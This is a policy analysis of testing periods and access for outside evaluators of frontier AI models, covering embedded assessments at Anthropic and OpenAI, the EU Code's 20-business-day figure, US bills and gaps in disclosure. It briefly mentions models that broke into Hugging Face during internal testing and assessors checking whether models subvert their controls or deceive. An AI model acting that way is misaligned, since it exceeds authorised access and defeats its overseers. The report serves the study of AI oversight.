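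The report gives an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March, which is four weeks. METR published it on 19 May, just over thirteen weeks after the window opened. *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a secondary summary of the report, divides the work into four phases that partly overlap:

- METR gathered information from late February to mid-March.
- It tested the models and wrote a private report for each company from early March to early April.
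- The companies reviewed what METR could disclose during April.
- METR prepared the public report from late April to mid-May.

If these dates are right, METR was still testing after the assessment window had closed. The window would then be the period the conclusions apply to, not the time METR spent on the work. About half of the thirteen weeks went into getting approval and writing. The month or so of testing is the part most comparable to METR's three weeks with GPT-5, and it had to cover models from four companies.

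METR used four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended tasks. Neither its progress report nor the summary of the risk report gives a headcount, so the project's thirteen weeks can't be converted into person-hours.

One METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic, or 120 person-hours at 40 hours a week, testing some of its internal monitoring and security systems. METR announced the results on 26 March. Charnock and colleagues call this work the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. It began separately from METR's report on the four companies, at the suggestion of someone at Anthropic, but METR used some of the findings in that report.

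METR openly describes the concessions it made to get the companies to take part. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so the four companies are those that finished, and others may have started and withdrawn. METR also wrote that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report, which some of METR's earlier agreements had given them.

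METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of companies' launch schedules, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. Testing independently of launches removes one cause of rushed work. If a scaffold breaks in the second week, for example, the evaluator can publish a week later without delaying a product launch.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next long assessment covered one company, Anthropic, and the narrower question of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays METR's account of the effort. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, a little over eleven weeks, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

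Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about 27 person-weeks, or 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week. That is roughly nine times the labour of the three-week exercise in March, but about an eighth of the 9,000 hours outsiders spent red teaming GPT-5. Counting the six METR employees reported to be in Anthropic's offices in October as full-time would more than double the figure, but they may have divided their time between this and other work.

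Even at two hours each, the interviews would account for only about 30 of the 1,100 hours. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the other material as internal performance data on released and unreleased models, records of computing and staffing, and employee surveys. The assessment also produced a second publication, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), so the 1,100 hours may cover both.

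After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. More time might not have removed this uncertainty. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too.

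Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. METR could tell readers about both decisions, which is a real safeguard, but it doesn't let anyone else check the estimate.

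### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and Apollo, and with Goodfire and Transluce, which study how models work and behave. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent six days in OpenAI's offices investigating how the models behaved in the Hugging Face incident. The two groups also carried out a separate three-week exercise on the company's monitoring of its AI agents.

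The table compares these arrangements with METR's two at Anthropic. "Not stated" means the accounts named in this section give no figure. Person-weeks are calculated from the other columns and assume full-time work.

| Assessment | Duration | Staff | Approximate labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | Three weeks | One | Three person-weeks |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, on Hugging Face | Six days on site | Not stated | Unknown |
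| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, on monitoring | Three weeks | Not stated | Unknown |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Eleven weeks | Equivalent of 2.5 full-time | 27 person-weeks |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Four months planned | Six | 104 person-weeks |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks planned | Not stated | Unknown |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown |
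| METR at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest commitment with published figures, a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. The team will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. This includes checking whether training rewards such behaviour, whether it appears in tests or in internal use, and whether it would be visible in a model's reasoning. Apollo doesn't say whether all six will work full time, but if they do, the total will be nearly four times METR's labour at Anthropic in the autumn.

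METR plans two assessments. The first concerns misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR will choose its own priorities within the agreed access, and can sample checkpoints and records from the run. The second, on monitoring, has only preliminary agreement.

Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training. OpenAI says this work is mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it is closer to outside help with development than to an independent check.

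Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests to see how well they detect behaviour such as deception. Its staff will have six weeks of access from early December to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. That period includes Christmas and New Year, so it may contain closer to five weeks of working days. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work, and must approve each participant. The two organisations intend to follow this with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

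The publication terms give OpenAI less control than a simple right of veto would. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo plans two reports and can explain how any redactions affect them. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version.

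However, Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. This restriction is awkward because one of the main reasons for embedded assessments is that models can be dangerous before release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in such a model, the oversight committee would learn of it, but Transluce could not publish the finding.

### Whether this is an employee's access

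Sam Altman promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The November agreements fall short of that promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but also concluded that the agreements fall short. He noted that OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under a White House accord but did not mention Altman's promise.

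In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem to be really allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

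These limits affect how much an assessor can do in the time available. An employee might mention in two minutes a problem that an outsider would need a week to find in the records, or would never think to look for. Apollo can publish what it learns from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee worried about a safety problem might also hesitate to raise it if the company must be told about the conversation first.

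OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments. The AI Evaluator Forum has, however, published proposed minimum conditions for such work, and Transluce will use them to document the terms of its pilot. OpenAI also said that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. This seems to be true, and it is more access than outside evaluators usually get.

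Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This delay is reasonable when publishing a flaw would help attackers, but it means the public may not hear about an assessment until some time after the work ends.

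Even full access would not settle what an assessor could prove, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, METR and Redwood were inside OpenAI's offices, but their access left gaps that a count of days on site would not reveal. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

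### Fixed, flexible or continuous

Charnock and colleagues compare three ways of deciding how long an embedded assessment should last. A fixed period is the easiest to agree on, because both sides know how many people they can spare and for how long. But they have to choose the length before the evaluators understand the company's systems, and the work stops on the planned date even if the evaluators have just found something important. The Hugging Face investigation was planned to take two days on site. It took six, because OpenAI agreed to two more visits so that the evaluators could clarify questions and deal with limitations in earlier drafts of their report.

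With a flexible period, the evaluators continue until they have completed agreed tests or gathered enough evidence to answer each question. This suits investigations where nobody knows in advance what the evaluators will find. However, neither the evaluators nor the company can plan staffing, and the two may disagree about when the evidence is sufficient. A maximum length would limit the commitment but bring back some of the problems of a deadline.

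Neither kind of assessment covers what happens after it ends, and a company can change its models and monitoring within weeks, so findings about March may not hold in June. Charnock and colleagues therefore think continuous assessment is probably already justified, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators who stay can check whether the company has fixed the problems they found, and don't have to learn its systems again each time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of internal risk assessors.

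Continuous assessment needs the most staff, and the company has to supervise and support the visiting evaluators indefinitely. Evaluators who spend years in the same offices may also become too close to the people they assess. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically review these evaluators' findings.

Evaluators can examine a training run while it is under way, so this kind of work need not delay a launch. The main constraint may be staffing. American regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. If each of the four companies in METR's report likewise had two full-time assessors, that would take 416 person-weeks a year, about 15 times the labour of METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators can spread their expertise across several developers, which would help if more companies took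 part. But few organisations are qualified to do this work, and Charnock and colleagues warn that these organisations may have to take staff away from testing models before release.

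## Minimum testing periods in codes, standards and proposed laws

Outside evaluators have mostly had to negotiate their time with each developer. The closest thing to a general minimum is one sentence in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies can choose to follow the Code to meet their obligations under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Code's safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The chapter's chairs expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies.

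### The Code's 20 business days

Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, signatories commit to giving their evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the test method and how new the method is. The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* states that "a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods.

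The sentence about the 20 days begins with "For example". Signatories firmly commit only to allowing enough time for competent work, and the 20 days illustrate what that usually means, although Charnock and colleagues at one point describe them as a requirement. A company could defend ten days for a well-tried test of a familiar risk, while 20 days might be too few for a method that nobody has used before.

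The Code doesn't define when the 20 days start. They cover designing the tests as well as running them, so a company could argue that the period begins before the evaluators have the model. An evaluator could argue that it begins only when evaluators have a near-final version. The end is clearer, since a signatory has to complete a full risk assessment before placing the model on the EU market.

The 20-day provision can delay a release but not internal use. During development, signatories only have to run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, which don't need to meet the standards in Appendix 3. The provision would not have delayed the internal testing in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

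The same terms apply to the company's own testers and to independent outside evaluators. Signatories commit to using both, except in two situations.

- The new model is as safe as an earlier one that has already been through the process, or safer. Its benchmark scores must be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from minor increases that add no material risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. A new flagship would seldom qualify, because companies usually release flagships for being more capable.
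- The company searched early and still found no qualified evaluator. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days, which is separate from the testing period. The company then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Signatories also don't have to repeat earlier assessments that still apply. This could save a lot of time in testing a model that comes out ten weeks after a similar one.

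The staffing terms specify no headcount or hours. Evaluation teams should have "adequate staffing", and the Code suggests qualifications for their members, such as a PhD or equivalent experience relevant to the risk, or three years of work in the field. Teams should also get enough computing power to run long tests, in parallel and repeatedly, and engineering help to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores. These terms address many of the problems that evaluators have complained about, including usage caps. But the company may rely on outside evaluators' own assurance that they have enough staff, which an evaluator hoping for access to the next model has some reason to give.

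### Enforcement in late 2026

A company that gives evaluators less than 20 days may still comply with the AI Act in another way. To establish a breach, the Commission would have to find that the company had failed in its duty under the Act to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies have had that duty since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model to test it, or ask a company to withdraw it.

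The European Commission has not rushed to use its heavier powers. In guidance on the change, it called technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and said they would continue as before. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August and adds that companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions.

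Press accounts differ on who received which questions. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies had received requests, mostly about safety and copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reported that the requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright, while only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety. Euractiv's account is more specific and probably more reliable.

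Virkkunen also told Euractiv that the Commission was interested in how much access developers give to outside evaluators. This is the first sign that a regulator with the power to compel an answer is asking about the subject. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission sends another, and can fine the company if it ignores that one too.

By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents and what they had changed since, according to a report relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who wanted the Commission to go further if necessary, with measures ranging from testing models itself to fines and removal from the market. It is still unclear whether giving an outside evaluator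 three working days could amount to a breach.

The Commission may also lack the staff to find out. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

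Signatories must report the access and resources that evaluators received, but they can submit that report up to 15 business days after release if the Commission's AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith. Until then, they owe only an interim report, which must justify the decision to release the model but can leave out the evaluators' resources. The AI Office might therefore not learn until three weeks after release that a testing period was very short.

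### AEF-1 and "substantially novel systems"

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, gives a similar figure with a narrower scope. It states that at least 20 business days "are often necessary" for the stages of an evaluation "when assessing substantially novel systems", as quoted by miclchen.

The two documents suggest about the same testing period for a model that is a big step up from its predecessors, but they differ on modest updates. Under the Code, 20 days is the usual figure for most risks and methods, so a company that allows less should have a reason. The AEF-1 sentence sets no such expectation for a system that isn't very new. This seems closer to how evaluators work in practice, but someone has to decide what "substantially novel" means, and the developer knows most about the model before testing begins.

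AEF-1 also covers only outside evaluations, and sets minimum conditions for doing them properly. No regulator enforces it, so it has effect only to the extent that evaluators and developers agree to follow it.

### Which testing periods reach 20 business days

Twenty business days are about 28 calendar days. The table converts some of the documented periods into weekdays, counting the first day of access but not the day of release, without adjusting for public holidays.

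| Model and evaluator | Weekdays | Reaches 20? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, outside red teamers | About 50 before launch | Yes, for the group |
| GPT-5.6, private red-teaming organisations | 26 before general release | Yes |
| GPT-5, METR | 20 before launch, 17 up to its preliminary results | Only if access lasted until launch |
| o3 and o4-mini, METR | 11 to 15 | No |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR | 11 up to its report | No |
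| GPT-5.5, SecureBio | 6 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5, UK AISI | 6 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6, CAISI | 5 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6, UK AISI | 3 | No |

GPT-4's outside experts also had several months. Google's "number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro is too vague to classify.

The periods that meet a minimum also need caveats. The GPT-4o figure covers a whole group, and each member may have had much less time. The GPT-5.6 total would be lower if the count stopped when OpenAI gave the model to its first trusted partners. METR's 20 weekdays with GPT-5 include three after its preliminary results, when it may no longer have had access.

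The short testing periods don't prove that any company breached the Code. The one for o3 came before the Code existed, and a company might justify the later ones by citing its own staff's work, other evaluators or earlier tests of a similar model. Still, the government institutes had between three and six weekdays with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, less than a third of the figure the Code treats as normal. If exceptions covered nearly every documented case, the rule would have little effect.

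### Voluntary tests and bills in the United States

In August 2026 the White House completed a framework, ordered by President Trump in June, for testing whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests are meant to take place before a model's wider release, but companies are free to decline. The government therefore can't use this framework to delay the release of a model whose developer declines testing.

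The government can still get a developer to delay a release by asking, as it did with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI gave to trusted partners before the general release. That request concerned one model, so other developers can't infer from it how long a preview should last.

Congress has three proposals before it that would go further, all summarised in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none has become law. Their main terms concern powers instead of a number of days:

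- The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Testing would then last as long as the regulator needed to reach a decision, which could be much longer or much shorter than 20 business days.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- The FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.

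An approval requirement has one clear advantage over a fixed period, because a bad result stops the release. When a fixed period ends, the company can release the model unless another rule prevents it. The Code has such a rule, which commits signatories to going ahead only if the risk is acceptable, but they judge that themselves.

### Waiting before a model is used inside the company

Two other proposals would apply earlier, to a company's own use of its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anna Wang has proposed 10 days of testing before internal use, rising towards 90.

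Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 calendar days would last about 43 to 64 business days, two to three times as long as the Code's period. Opus 4.6 was released 73 days after Opus 4.5, so a 60-day wait would have taken up most of that gap and a 90-day wait would have exceeded it, although Opus 4.6 might not have counted as "much stronger".

Under Amodei's proposal, staff could presumably use the new model for other work during the wait, including testing it and studying its safety. Wang's would delay internal use itself, which fits better with the worry that a model might do harm as soon as employees start relying on it. Ten days is also a modest start. Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before giving its staff the model.

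The table lists the terms of each rule and proposal. "Not stated" means the accounts named in this section don't give the term.

| Rule or proposal | Clock starts | Clock stops | What it blocks | Whom it binds | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, 20 business days | Undefined | Before release in the EU | Release, if testing is inadequate | Companies that signed | Fine or withdrawal if the company has also breached the AI Act |
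| AEF-1, 20 business days | Not stated | Not stated | Nothing by law | Those who adopt it | No legal penalty |
| US cyber tests | Not stated | Before wider release | Nothing | Companies that volunteer | No penalty for declining |
| GPT-5.6 preview | First partner access | General release | General release | OpenAI, for one model | Not stated |
| MONITOR Act | Not stated | Government approval | Release | Developers of advanced models | Not stated |
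| FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts | Not stated | Not stated | Models the government finds dangerous | Frontier developers | Not stated |
| Amodei, 60 to 90 days | Not stated | End of the wait | Using a much stronger model to build the next | Frontier developers | Not stated |
| Wang, 10 days rising towards 90 | Not stated | Start of internal use | Internal use | Not stated | Not stated |

### For and against a fixed minimum

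The main reason to set a minimum testing period is competition. A company that tests for four weeks while its rivals test for one may lose customers to them, even if all of them would prefer to test for longer. A minimum that applies to every company removes this disadvantage. EU officials have warned that competition is leading companies to release powerful models without enough safety testing, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. But the argument works only if the rule covers all the serious competitors, and the Code covers only the companies that signed it, for models they sell in Europe.

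A fixed number would also help evaluators. They now have to ask for time from companies whose goodwill they need, and they can't plan their staffing until the companies answer. Charnock and colleagues expect shared standards to cut the time both sides spend negotiating terms. A number is also easy to check, whereas a company can call almost any period "adequate".

One objection to minimum testing periods is that delay also harms people. A model that is good at finding security flaws can help defenders repair them, but they can't use it during testing. How much this matters depends largely on what attackers already have. If they can use a rival model that is nearly as good, the delay mostly hurts defenders. If the new model is far ahead of all others, defenders have less to fear while they wait, and there is more reason to find out what the model can do before release.

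Giving selected defenders early access would reduce the downside of delaying release, and Anthropic did something like this with Mythos Preview. But the rule would then need to limit how many partners can have access before a preview counts as a release. Otherwise a company could give the model to its largest customers on the first day and count the next four weeks as testing.

Companies could also meet the minimum without giving evaluators what they need. An evaluator might get 20 days with an early checkpoint that differs a lot from the final model, or 20 days on a shared connection that reaches its usage cap every morning. The minimum could also become the normal amount, so that a company willing to allow six weeks allows only four. The Code's terms on computing, engineering help and access are meant to prevent some of this, but they depend on words like "adequate" and "appropriate", which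 a fixed number was supposed to replace. It would help to count the days only from when evaluators have a working connection to a version close to the final one.

The hardest objection to answer is that a single minimum period does not account for how new the model is. UK AISI already had its tests ready and produced useful results on Opus 4.6 in three working days. Requiring another 17 days would have added little. Charnock and colleagues grade the depth of access, with basic access for minor updates and much more for large jumps in capability. Minimum testing periods could be graded in the same way.

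The difficulty is that someone has to judge how new the model is before the testing that would show it. Under the Code, whether a company needs outside evaluators depends on a comparison of scores on quick benchmarks. This comparison is easy and reasonably objective, but it can be wrong. It might have put o1-preview among the models that needed little testing, because o1-preview did worse than public models until METR adapted the scaffold. A safer rule would make 20 days the default and allow a shorter period only if an outside evaluator agrees, after a first look at the model, that it is enough.

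## What companies do not disclose about testing effort

Developers rarely publish how long their testing lasted, and a minimum testing period can't work unless somebody records this. Developers also leave out most other measures of effort. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. All three developers included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were in none of the reports.

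### Six missing quantities

The largest gap is probably the number of hours a developer's own staff spend testing a model. For its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, the Future of Life Institute asked companies for a less detailed figure, the approximate number of full-time technical staff working mainly on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic named teams but gave no numbers. The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, answered 20 to 30. Without staff hours, outsiders can't tell whether a company's total testing effort has risen or fallen. They also can't check OpenAI's argument that automation has made its testing more efficient, because a drop in staff hours could mean that the company had automated the work or stopped doing it.

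Developers also rarely give the date on which they first tested a checkpoint, so we can't calculate how long testing lasted. That date would help put short periods of outside testing in context, since five days after four months of internal work is very different from five days after two weeks. The date when staff across the company began using the model is usually missing too. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI said that outsiders finished their tests only after broad internal use had begun, while Meta said that its outside tests finished first. Without the date, we can't tell whether OpenAI's staff had been using the model for two days or two months by the time the outside tests finished.

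If a model changes after testing, the results may not apply to the released version. OpenAI said that it ran all the internal evaluations in GPT-5's system card on the final checkpoint. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google chose the option saying that it had described all later changes in the model's documentation, but then explained that there had been "very minor fine-tuning changes" which the model card did not mention. The changes probably were minor, but readers of the card could not judge that for themselves. OpenAI's answer for GPT-5.5 is unknown, because the published table repeats Google's text in OpenAI's column, apparently by mistake.

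Companies also don't disclose how long they spend on fixes. Without that figure, we can't tell a month of testing from a week of testing and three weeks of fixes, or whether the testers' findings arrived early enough to change anything. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the standard used in the comparison of model reports, has a similar criterion, which covers how long the relevant teams had to consider the results before deployment. Developers can meet the minimum with a vague statement, but for full credit they must give a rough estimate in dates, days or full-time-equivalent staff time.

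Companies also do not disclose how many people with relevant expertise reviewed the results. Suppose a biology test produces 3,000 answers and a specialist needs five minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take 250 hours, or about two weeks for three specialists and two and a half days for twelve. A company with three specialists and four days must have relied on samples or automated grading. That may be reasonable, but readers who don't know the number of specialists can't tell how likely it is that someone competent saw the worrying answers.

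Finally, companies do not disclose which tests they planned and then dropped for lack of time. If a system card doesn't mention a test, the developer may have thought it unnecessary, run out of time, or run it and kept the result private. Readers therefore can't conclude that a model did well on a test just because no bad result was reported. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, includes a question about evaluations that were run on earlier versions and never reported.

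In a few cases, companies have explained why an outside tester did not formally assess or directly evaluate a model. Anthropic published Apollo's explanation of why it gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, because METR had limited capacity and prioritized a longer assessment of the company. Without that answer, readers might have assumed that OpenAI had denied METR access.

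### Three rounds of the company survey

The Future of Life Institute first published companies' answers about outside access in July 2025. It asked for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release, and offered five answers: less than one week, or more than one, two, three or five weeks. OpenAI answered more than two weeks, for o3, and Zhipu answered more than three. xAI said it had commissioned no such testing. Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Meta did not respond (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

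The institute repeated the question in two later editions. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond in the 2026 round, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than two weeks (o3) | More than two weeks (GPT-5) | More than two weeks (GPT-5.5) |
| Google | No response | More than three weeks (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | More than two weeks (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
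| xAI | No outside testing | More than five weeks (Grok 4) | No response |
| Zhipu, later Z.ai | More than three weeks | Probably more than three weeks (GLM-4.6) | No outside testing |
| Anthropic | No response | Probably left blank | Left blank |
| Meta | No response | No response | Left blank |
| DeepSeek | No response | No response | No response |
| Alibaba | Not included | No response | No response |
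| Mistral | Not included | Not included | No response |

OpenAI gave the same answer three times, but its longest window could have changed by almost a week without changing the answer. Google's answer fell by one band, which could mean a drop of one day (from 22 to 21) or 20 days (from 35 to 15). Google also said in December that its outside testers had delivered interim findings before launch and continued afterwards, so some of the period may have come after release.

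If OpenAI's answer for GPT-5 is accurate, METR probably did not have 20 business days of continuous access to the model. If METR had kept its access for all 28 days until launch, OpenAI should have chosen "more than three weeks". METR's access may have ended around the time it shared its preliminary results, or been interrupted when it changed checkpoints. OpenAI may also have simply repeated its July answer.

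The answers from xAI and Zhipu are harder to use. xAI went from no outside testing to the longest period anyone reported, but did not name the evaluators. In the same edition, the institute recommended that xAI allow more testing before release than it had for Grok 4, which is hard to reconcile with xAI's answer. Zhipu wrote in July 2025 that it intended to share its model with independent organisations, which it also did not name, so its "more than three weeks" might have been a plan rather than a record of completed testing.

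In its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), the Future of Life Institute told companies they could skip questions that were difficult or inconvenient, and asked them not to share confidential information. The experts who grade the companies on safety see the answers, so a company with a short testing period has a reason not to disclose it. But a company might also not answer because it doesn't track the information or has promised an evaluator confidentiality.

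### How confidentiality shapes the record

OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts, which is more than most developers have done. One excerpt requires assessors to get written approval before they publish or disclose their work. The same excerpt makes unreleased models and their outputs confidential, including any work the assessor produced by using them. Another makes the terms of the agreement confidential.

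An assessor can avoid some of these restrictions by waiting until the model is public, then running the same tests on the released version and publishing the results without approval. But the new tests can't show when pre-release access began, how many days were lost to a broken connection or how many people worked over a weekend. If the agreement covers these facts, the assessor needs permission to publish them. The excerpts don't mention dates or hours specifically, but they define confidential information so broadly that a cautious lawyer would probably advise asking for permission.

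One excerpt ends confidentiality after two years for most information, but not for trade secrets. This term may not apply to all testers, because OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative and this one seems to come from a different kind of contract. If it did, those who worked on o1-preview in September 2024 could already describe the experience, and GPT-5's testers could do so from the summer of 2027.

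OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had received sensitive information. METR wrote that it had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential material and intellectual property, not approving conclusions about risk. The review did not lead METR to change its conclusions, takeaways or tone, or to make any other changes that it considered problematic.

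METR also said that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so it warned against treating the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR still thought the evaluation was an excellent step forward, and that developers could reasonably check outsiders' reports for sensitive details.

METR's account of the review is credible, partly because METR volunteered the unflattering part. But the post gives no dates or hours for the testing, and we don't know why. The approval requirement alone doesn't explain the omission, since METR published dates for its work on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the dates of SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 are also public. METR may not have thought the dates were important.

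OpenAI told the institute that some evaluators themselves prefer to keep their full findings private, and gave some of the government testing by CAISI and UK AISI as an example. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who know these arrangements first-hand but would also benefit from better terms.

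Evaluators also depend on what a developer's employees feel free to tell them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

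Neither account is detailed enough to settle what happened. Korbak said he was given no further explanation, and OpenAI did not say which information was involved. The three researchers feared that communications about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak openly about safety. If so, evaluators could lose information even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers, because employees who aren't sure what they are allowed to share may say nothing. None of this shows that OpenAI was hiding how long its tests took.

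### Which way the published record is biased

The published average will be misleading if people publish only the long access periods that make a developer look good, or only the embarrassingly short ones. Suppose five evaluators had access for 3, 5, 10, 15 and 27 days, an average of 12. If the developer published only the two longest periods, readers would calculate an average of 21 days. If a journalist found only the two shortest, the journalist would calculate an average of 4 days.

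If both happened, the four published windows would average 12.5 days, which is almost right, but only by luck. Readers would still wrongly think that evaluators had either very little time or quite a lot.

The public record seems to contain both kinds of bias. Evaluators depend on companies' goodwill, as Lawrence Chan told Axios, and this discourages them from publicising short testing windows. But an evaluator may mention a short window because it weakens the results, and a tester who had plenty of time is unlikely to contact a reporter about it. Nobody has the data to say which bias is larger.

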